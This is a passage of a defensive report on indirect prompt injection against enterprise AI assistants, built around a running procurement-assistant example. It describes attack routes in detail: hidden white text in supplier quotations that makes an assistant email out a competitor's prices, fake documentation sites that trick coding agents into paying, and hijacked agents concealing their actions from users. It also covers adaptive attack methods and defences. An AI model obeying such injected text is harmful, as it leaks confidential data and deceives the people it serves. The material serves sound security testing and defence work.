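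Google also reports that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure isn't enough to forecast further growth. Google gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each monthly archive. If injections were equally common in both, an archive of three billion pages would contain 50% more of them than one of two billion.

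Another limitation for enterprise assistants is that the archive contains public web pages but no private email, and it leaves out most social media. The count is weak evidence of how often a purchasing department receives an injected instruction, so the figure of one in 10,000 used earlier for the procurement assistant remains an assumption.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, drawing on what the company's products encountered. It identifies 22 techniques for constructing injections. The attackers' aims include data theft, unauthorised payments and the promotion of phishing sites. One page advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and hid text telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but knows of no confirmed case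 in which this trick worked on a real advertisement checker. It ranks attacks by intended harm partly because it has little information on which ones succeed.

Unit 42's list of earlier cases includes job applicants who hide text in their résumés so that an AI screener will recommend them. This is the case most relevant to purchasing, because a supplier could easily do the same in a quotation and might regard it as aggressive marketing. Such hidden text is probably a more likely threat to the procurement assistant than an elaborate theft like EchoLeak, and blocking the ways for data to leave would not prevent it.

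*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, released by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes the clearest attempt to take money from an agent. The attack targeted coding agents, which write software and search the web when they meet an error. The attacker built a website that posed as the documentation of a Python library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for that library. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence to resolve the error. The attacker repeated this claim in structured data meant for search engines. Some agents may trust such data more than ordinary text. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site generated a fake licence key.

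Zscaler visited the site with its own agent, which could browse and pay but had no real money and no spending limit. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four paid. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat its address as official. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the genuine site. Without the genuine site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. Zscaler says an agent could save such a mistake to a document store and repeat it in later answers, though it didn't test this.

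Zscaler's description of these results as "real-world impact" is too strong. The websites were real, but the only agents known to have paid were Zscaler's own. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment of the right amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

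In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Most of the web attempts that Google found lacked skill, but ready-made tools could lead to more capable attacks by letting unskilled attackers use skilled attackers' methods. The criminals developing these tools may not have used them successfully, however.

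### Confirmed losses

None of these reports identifies a company that lost data or money because its assistant obeyed an injected instruction. Summaries can easily blur the difference between a demonstrated attack and an actual loss. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), a page from a monitor that labels news stories about AI harm, contains contradictory entries on the same flaw. One classes it as a hazard because Google fixed it before any harm occurred, and another says it directly caused harm by leaking corporate information. Anyone counting incidents from such a list could easily count researchers' demonstrations as thefts.

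The lack of confirmed losses is limited evidence of safety, because companies may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and the request that carried the data would have gone to a Microsoft service that employees use all day. However, Google searched billions of web pages and did not find the published data-theft techniques, which suggests that few criminals were using them there in early 2026. Most of the companies warning about the danger sell protection against it, so their findings deserve more weight than their descriptions of how serious it is.

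Successful thefts through enterprise assistants have probably been uncommon so far, though many may have gone undetected. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

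### The procurement assistant's exposure map

The procurement assistant is in some respects easier to attack than Copilot was. It routinely reads suppliers' emails, whereas EchoLeak needed a long email to make sure Copilot would retrieve it. The procurement assistant can also send email on its own. Copilot couldn't, as Reddy and Gujral note, so EchoLeak needed links, images and a Microsoft service to get data out.

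| List | Item | What the company should know |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Suppliers' emails, including subject lines and sender names | Anyone who knows the department's address can write one |
| Way in | Quotations and other attachments | They may contain invisible text or metadata |
| Way in | Contract store | The other party may have drafted some of the clauses |
| Way in | Memory notes | A note may repeat what a supplier's email claimed |
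| Way in | Buyers' messages | Buyers paste in outsiders' text, and a link might open the assistant with a question already filled in |
| Private source | Contract store | It holds every supplier's agreed prices and terms |
| Private source | Other suppliers' emails and quotations | They reveal current bids |
| Private source | Memory notes | They may record price checks and negotiating positions |
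| Private source | Current conversation and system prompt | They show what the buyer wants and which rules the assistant follows |
| Way out | Email tool | It can send data to an outsider without anyone clicking |
| Way out | Clickable links | A buyer has to click before data leaves |
| Way out | Images, if the chat window loads them | Data leaves as soon as the answer appears |
| Way out | New memory notes | They carry an instruction into later conversations |
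| Way out | The answer itself | A false statement does harm if a buyer acts on it |

The shortest route to data theft takes one email in and one email out. A supplier emails a quotation with an instruction hidden in white text to send back a competitor's prices. The assistant searches the contract store, finds the prices and emails them to the supplier. This route avoids every browser safeguard that EchoLeak had to bypass. The system prompt forbids sharing the prices, but the model may follow the hidden instruction instead.

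The contract store appears on two of the lists and memory on all three. Employees tend to regard both as internal, so an engineer who asked only which sources were "external" would omit them from the list of ways in. The entry on images depends on a condition that the company can test in a few minutes. An engineer can have the assistant display an image from the company's own web server, then check whether the server recorded a request.

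The map has five ways in, four private sources and three exits that can carry data directly to an outsider, which makes 60 possible paths for theft. The company can't test every wording of an attack on every path, but it can remove whole groups of paths with limits that work even when the model has been fooled. Blocking images would remove 20 paths, and restricting the email tool would remove another 20, including the shortest one.

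The company needs to update the map whenever it adds a tool or a data source. If the assistant gained web search, for example, any page on the internet could be used to give it malicious instructions, and a hijacked assistant could leak a competitor's price by including it in a search query to an outside service.

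## Testing how well a system resists prompt injection

The exposure map shows the procurement company where an attacker could get in and what they could take, but not how often the assistant would follow the attacker's instructions. To measure that, someone has to attack a copy of the assistant and count the successes. The count depends heavily on the attack method. For one model in the tests described below, under 1% of attacks succeeded with one method and over 95% with another.

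### The parts of a test

A test case starts with a legitimate task, such as a buyer asking whether a quotation changes the delivery terms. The tester then places the injected text somewhere an outsider could write, such as the body of the quotation. The attacker's goal has to be specific enough to check, for example emailing a competitor's contract price to an outside address. If the tester puts an invented price in the test copy of the contract, a program can search the outgoing mail for it. The check should use the record of the assistant's actions, because a hijacked assistant may tell the buyer that nothing unusual happened. The tester also sets an attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets at each case, and measures utility, the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completes, with and without an attack present.

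Most of this format comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 cases. A short program for each task and each goal inspects the mailbox, calendar or bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an AI judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

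AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases.

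More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains. If the agent can't complete the task when a user requests it, a failed attack is not evidence of resistance.

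Small faults in scoring can distort all of these numbers. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo cases in which the injected text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail the task. They also found a check that required exactly one new message in a recipient's inbox, so an agent failed if it sent the right message and then another. Correcting such faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

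Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a worse fault in Agent Security Bench, another widely used test. The test added the attacker's tools to the agent's tools, whether or not the agent had chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many developers ran only the attacks that came with it. By mid-2025 those attacks no longer worked on new frontier models, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report. A low success rate for AgentDojo's original attacks is now weak evidence that a model resists prompt injection, since nearly every recent model achieves it.

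Testers call attacks from a published list static, and call an attack adaptive if the attacker revises the text in response to how the target or its defence reacts. A developer can adjust a defence until every attack on a published list fails, but a real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. Each attack repeated a cycle of proposing candidate texts, running them against the defended model, scoring the results, and using the best to write the next batch. The candidates came from mathematical optimisation, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model reworded earlier candidates, or more than 500 people in an online contest. Developers had reported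 near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two defences that work by changing the prompt let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. One of them repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model won't lose track of it. The search found attacks that presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's, so repeating the request didn't help.

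These attackers had large amounts of computing power, and some could see inside the model, which few criminals could do with a hosted one. Nasr and colleagues justify assuming such strong attackers by saying that they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, and that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day on rented hardware breaks it. That seems right for judging a defence, but a company estimating its own risk also needs to know how many attempts a break takes, which a success rate of 95% doesn't show. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so their percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

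Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own defence, a model that rewrites each tool result before the agent reads it, and found the same pattern. None of AgentDojo's static attacks got past it. After they added disguised injections and then an attacker that revised its text over ten rounds, attacks succeeded in 30% of Slack cases.

### Attempts and scenarios

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The range of 0.5% to 8.5% used earlier for the procurement assistant is the success rate per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, in all 37. For a company whose assistant faces an attacker who keeps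 trying, 35% is the more relevant figure for Opus.

The definition of success also lowered the rates. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. This leaves out attacks that do harm but are disclosed, as when the procurement assistant emails a competitor's prices to a supplier and then tells the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the concealment check. For Opus 4.5 only 24% passed, which implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

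Other conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound applies only to attackers of similar skill, and later work suggests that automated attackers can do better than people. Most of the models also ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them weaker than in normal use.

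The competition also showed that test results depend on which model the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor who collects attacks on an old or weak model and replays them on a new one will make the new model look more resistant than it is. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the same model they had broken, because models' answers vary. Testers should therefore run each attack several times before recording a failure.

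### Why a single-attempt rate cannot be scaled up

It's tempting to work out the effect of many attempts from the rate for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that test this formula. The researchers, mostly at Perplexity, which runs a browser agent, collected tens of thousands of injections from live web pages. They then attacked seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. The first attempt used the injection as found. After each failure, one model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, while the software reset the test environment. A task counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

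| Model attacked | Tasks broken at first try | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Measured, up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |

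The formula gives 1 − 0.9951⁶⁴, or about 27%, for GPT-5.5 and 1 − 0.9795⁶⁴, or about 73%, for Sonnet 5. The measured rates were 65% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5, so a buyer who chose the model with the lower first-try rate would have picked the one that failed twice as often over 64 tries. Chance doesn't explain the reversal, even though the first-try rates rest on only about five successful attacks for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 5. At the extremes of the 95% confidence intervals for those rates, the formula still gives a lower figure for GPT-5.5 (at most about 52%) than for Sonnet 5 (at least about 56%).

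The formula fails partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 21 of the 1,024 tasks always break and the rest never do. The share of tasks broken is 2.05% after one attempt and still 2.05% after 64 identical attempts. In general, if task i breaks with probability p_i, the expected share broken after k independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all tasks. This average is never higher than the value the formula gives for the mean probability, and it tends to fall further below that value the more the probabilities vary between tasks.

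The competition shows the same effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios if all were equally hard, but they broke 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain some of the gap.

Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from a failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt. The first try used injections already circulating on the web, which a model may have learned to ignore, while later tries used versions revised for that model and task. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 had the same first-try rate but ended 16 points apart, so that rate was a poor guide to how well either would resist revised attacks.

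For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 28% at eight attempts, but Chen and colleagues measured 79%. The formula seems to fit at 64 attempts only because nearly every attack had succeeded by then.

The earlier estimate for the procurement assistant, that an attacker who sends 200 emails to a highly resistant model can expect about one success, therefore holds only for emails like the average competition entry. A supplier whose first 20 emails fail to get at a particular contract may never succeed, while one who learns from the assistant's replies may need far fewer than 200. The supplier can also do some of this learning out of the company's sight, by renting the same model, building a rough copy of the assistant and practising on it.

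The attacker's goal also makes a large difference. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 81% of the tasks where the attacker wanted only to alter the answer, and on 29% of those that required an action such as sending a message or editing a file. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%. The procurement company has to care about both kinds of attack, since hidden text that makes the assistant praise a supplier's quotation only has to alter the answer. Finishing the user's task doesn't show that the agent resisted an attack. In a separate run on Flash-Lite behind a filter, the agent finished the user's task in 182 of 194 successful attacks that involved an action of this kind.

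### Stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, some models looked close to safe by the older measures. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from the public competition's arena succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suspected the attacks had become too weak to reveal anything, so they built a stronger attacker.

The attacker is a group of 16 copies of a language model, working in eight teams. Each copy proposes injections, sees how the target responds, and can read the other copies' notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts. Together, the copies get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected text is meant to make the agent record a set of vital signs in a health tracker. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right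 values.

Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios each model resisted. The table converts these shares to attack success rates (the share each model failed to resist) to match the other tests.

| Model attacked | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
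| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The Flash models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any of 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13, and in 34 with the larger budget. A model's measured resistance can therefore fall after release, without any change to the model, because a better attacker becomes available. Differences of a few points in the table mean little, since another table in the same report shows Gemini 3.8 Flash breaking Gemini 3.6 Flash in 83% of scenarios instead of 89%.

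These rates don't apply directly to a commercial product, for two reasons. First, Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini models without the safeguards that Google places around them, such as classifiers that look for injections. Second, the attacker's goals were harmless tool calls, chosen at random from an unrelated field. They chose harmless goals because a model may follow an injection but refuse an obviously harmful act, and they wanted to measure only whether it follows injections. A model that made these harmless calls might well refuse to email out a password. An attacker might assemble a theft from steps that each look harmless, but the report doesn't test that.

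They ran one small test with Google's safeguards on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and at most 25 tries, they broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, or 7.5%. On the harmless goals, with the safeguards off and 150 tries, the same attacker broke the same model in about 89%. The safeguards, the goals and the number of tries all changed between the two tests, so nobody can tell how much protection the safeguards gave.

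A strong attacker can still overlook a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AUTOPI* that testers should also report coverage, meaning how many different techniques they tried and how many worked. They cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to imitate the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique but evidently didn't use it enough. An automated attacker rewarded only for successes tends to repeat whatever worked before, so a high success rate doesn't show that it searched thoroughly.

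### Reading a vendor's figure

If a vendor tells the procurement company that its model has an attack success rate of 1%, the company should first ask what the 1% is a percentage of and how many attempts the attacker had. A success rate of 1% of scenarios after 100 adaptive attempts at each would be an excellent result, but 1% of single attempts could describe Kimi K2, which failed on 95% of tasks within 64 attempts. The most useful answer would give the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100.

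It also matters which model or people wrote the attacks, how recently, and what they could see. In the DeepMind tests, letting a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker read the target's reasoning raised its success rate against Gemini 4 Argon from 0% to 8%. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker the user's request and call this assumption deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and risks discovery with every failure. The assumption is more realistic for the procurement assistant than for most systems, because a supplier who sends a quotation can guess fairly well what the buyer will ask about it.

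The company should also find out which safeguards were running during the vendor's tests, and ask for results both for the model alone and for the product as sold. If the vendor tested with a filter that the company's contract doesn't include, the results apply to a different system. Results for the model alone may understate how well the product resists prompt injection.

The attacker's goals in the test should resemble the ones the company fears, including goals that look harmless, such as getting the assistant to describe a supplier as reliable. A vendor that tests only for blatant theft doesn't cover these harmless-looking goals.

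A test has to measure utility in the same runs, and with the same settings, as attack success, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In BrowseSafe++, a filter that reduced successful attacks also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%. A similar loss would cause the procurement assistant, which handles 50,000 items a day, to fail on about 3,300 more of them, and the company may prefer a weaker filter.

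Few vendors will have tested a set-up like the company's, so the company should also run its own test. The exposure map gives 60 paths for theft. Adding one case per way in where the attacker wants only a false answer gives five more, for 65 scenarios in total. With 64 adaptive attempts at each, the test needs at most 4,160 runs, about a twelfth of the assistant's daily load. Even if no attack succeeds, the true share of breakable scenarios could be nearly 5%, and higher against a better attacker.

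The hard part of testing is finding a good attacker. Kurakin and colleagues say that most researchers withhold their attack software for fear of misuse. Of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the one public adaptive tool they could run broke only 2, while their own attacker broke 6. Damianakis and Psounis have since released their attack software. A company that uses a free tool and finds nothing should try a second tool or hire human testers before it relies on the result. If any attacker gets a competitor's price into an outgoing email, the company has enough reason to restrict the email tool, whatever the overall success rate.

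## Filters and training that make injection less likely to succeed

Restricting the email tool limits what a hijacked assistant can do, but the company can also make hijacking less likely. Its software can mark outsiders' text as data, scan that text before the model reads it, and check the model's tool calls before carrying them out. The developer can train the model to resist injected instructions. These defences lower the share of attacks that succeed but don't guarantee that any particular attack will fail.

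### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes how outside text appears in the model's input. The simplest version puts markers around each email or document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between the markers. Other versions alter the text itself, for example by putting an unusual character between words or encoding the whole passage. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

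These methods take a few lines of code and add little delay. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The average task took between 3.5 and 7.7 seconds, depending on the setting, and spotlighting added 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. But spotlighting gave little protection. It reduced the average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack from 33.3% to 29.1%, and changed the success rate of an attack that forges the markers around chat messages by only half a percentage point. Sandwiching reduced the average to 17.1%, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always defeated it.

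Marking did better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents that run commands on a computer by hiding attacks in files, file names and program output. The researchers compared five defences on up to ten tasks where, without a defence, attacks succeeded about three times as often as the benchmark's average of 19.6%.

| Defence | Attack success rate on the vulnerable tasks |
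|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit warning in the prompt against injected instructions | 14.3% |
| Labelled markers around each piece of outside text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

The explicit warning worked best, but its effect on the user's own task varied widely between models. Task completion under attack rose by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on two of the five models. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard screen chat for harmful content, which may be why they missed so many instructions hidden in files.

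The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. For four of the five models, Nguyen and colleagues ran the prompt-based defences on only seven of the tasks, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, so the procurement company should probably do it, then rerun its tests of ordinary work to see whether the assistant has become too cautious.

### Classifiers that scan incoming text

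An injection classifier, like the one that EchoLeak evaded in Copilot, is usually a small separate model. Developers train it on examples of injections and ordinary text, and it scores each new text. If the score passes a threshold, the software discards the text or alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages. Some filters instead use a language model to cut out suspicious passages and pass on the rest.

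*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, four of them filters, against an attacker with modest resources. A language model writes an injection, receives only the number of user tasks the injection hijacked, infers what might have blocked it on the others, and tries again. It gets six rounds and no information about which defence the agent uses. A dishonest supplier could get similar feedback by checking whether a competitor's prices arrive.

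PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted. Adaptation also raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI's classifier. PIGuard still helped, since the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. The results also depended on the underlying model. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, adaptation raised the success rate against PIGuard to only 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a vendor who tested on that model could report a near-zero success rate even for a filter that did nothing.

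The defences that worked best in AutoDojo restrict the agent's actions or trace where its data came from. Filters were least effective when the user let outside text determine what the agent did. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything, and in 54.2% of cases where it amounted to "do whatever is on this list". An injection in such a list can look like one more item, without the commanding language the filter has learned to recognise. A buyer who asks whether a quotation changes the delivery terms is therefore safer than one who tells the assistant to deal with whatever the supplier needs.

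Estimates of how much these filters disrupt ordinary work vary widely. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. In the tests by He, Wang and colleagues, an agent completed 62 of 97 ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 60 without it, although a Llama model lost about five points. Both teams used AgentDojo tasks, but their models and mix of settings differed, and they may have set up the filter differently. The procurement company can measure the disruption to its own work by running a filter on a few thousand old emails and counting the legitimate ones it flags.

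### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company installs a filter that detects 95% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean items. If 5 of its 50,000 daily items carry an injection, the filter catches an average of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 of them a day. It also flags 0.005 × 49,995 ≈ 250 clean items. Of the roughly 255 daily alerts, 4.75/255, or 1.9%, are for actual injections.

An employee who spent two minutes on each alert would need eight and a half hours a day to find fewer than five injections, and would probably soon start dismissing alerts without reading them. If the software discarded flagged items automatically, the company would lose 250 legitimate emails and documents a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

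The share of alerts that are real depends on how common injections are. With 50 a day instead of the assumed five, it would be about 16%. The 95% detection rate is also uncertain because it was measured on the attacks in a test set. The rate is lower against a supplier who rewrites an injection until it passes the filter, as AutoDojo's results show.

The company would get far fewer false alarms by checking only the assistant's consequential actions. If the assistant sends 2,000 emails a day, a check on outgoing email with the same 0.5% false-alarm rate would hold back about ten legitimate emails a day, which a buyer could review in a few minutes.

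### Checking tool calls before they run

A check on tool calls tries to establish whether the user's request or an outsider's text led to the call the assistant is about to make. Asking the model to explain itself is unreliable, because a hijacked model may produce a plausible excuse. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead replays the same conversation when the agent proposes a tool call, with the outside text rewritten to keep its information but weaken its commands. The software allows the call if the agent still proposes essentially the same one, and attributes it to an injection if it disappears or changes substantially.

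Suppose a quotation contains a hidden instruction to email a competitor's prices to the supplier. In the replay, the quotation still gives its own prices and dates, but the hidden text no longer works as an instruction. The assistant then has no reason to send the email, so AttriGuard blocks the call. MELON, an earlier method, hides the user's request instead. If the assistant still makes a tool call without that request, the outside text probably caused it.

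AttriGuard roughly doubled token use and reduced completion of ordinary tasks by about 3%. None of the fixed attacks succeeded against it. Adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences in the test. The same team designed AttriGuard and adapted the attacks on it, so the result needs independent confirmation. AttriGuard isn't meant to stop attacks that only change an answer, such as hidden text that makes the assistant praise a supplier. It also doesn't cover cases where the user has authorised the outside text to decide the action.

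The next table shows the trade-offs of several defences in He, Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B. The attack figures are averages over the five kinds of fixed attack. DataSentinel is a detector that gives a separate model a small task with a known answer and flags any text that distracts the model from that task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Added time per task |
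|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% | none |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 57.7% | 43.3% | 0.3 to 1.5 seconds |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 60.8% | 49.1% | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 10.3% | 63.9% | 25.5% | 0.7 to 1.1 seconds |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 3.3% | 63.9% | 33.8% | 1.0 to 1.5 seconds |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 23.4% | 57.7% | 36.1% | 12 to 39 seconds |
| MELON (tool-call check) | 3.9% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 4.5 to 13.5 seconds |

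Each ordinary task counts for about one point, so differences of two or three points in that column mean little. The drop under attack is much larger for the two classifiers. When they find an injection, they discard the whole tool result, including the information the user needed. Anyone who can add a suspicious sentence to a shared document may therefore be able to stop the assistant from reading the document.

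### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to resist injection. Under an instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's, and tool results come last. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI labels each input with its rank and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. An email arrives as a tool result, so the model should use the information in it without following any instructions it contains.

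The model learns this ranking from examples and may learn it imperfectly. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on an instruction hierarchy, yet the fixed attacks that He, Wang and colleagues ran on AgentDojo succeeded against it 47.3% of the time. In the same model, Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style counted for more than its role tag. Gpt-oss-20b is small by current standards, so larger commercial models may follow the hierarchy more reliably.

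Models can also learn to recognise the typical wording of attacks instead of their source. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that each read as a plausible step in the user's work, keeping the attacker's goal and the position of the text. The number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and from 7 to 16 against PIGuard.

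### Training on generated attacks

Adversarial training tries to make a model resist injection by showing it a wide range of attacks. An automated attacker searches for injections that work, and the developer then trains the model to finish the user's task despite them. In OpenAI's GPT-Red, the largest published example, an attacker model trains together with a varied group of defender models. The attacker can rewrite one tool result or a few unprotected files, try drafts on a defender, and submit the best one. It earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

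OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far, but write that "robustness remains far from solved". Their examples of attack goals are stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. These don't include biasing recommendations, so a purchasing department should test for that itself.

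He, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker that finds more injections produces a better defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They trained the model on each collection, both by reinforcement learning and by imitation of correct behaviour, and did the same with a Llama model. They then tested the trained models against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, they chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

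The table shows the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column shows the result of training on attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
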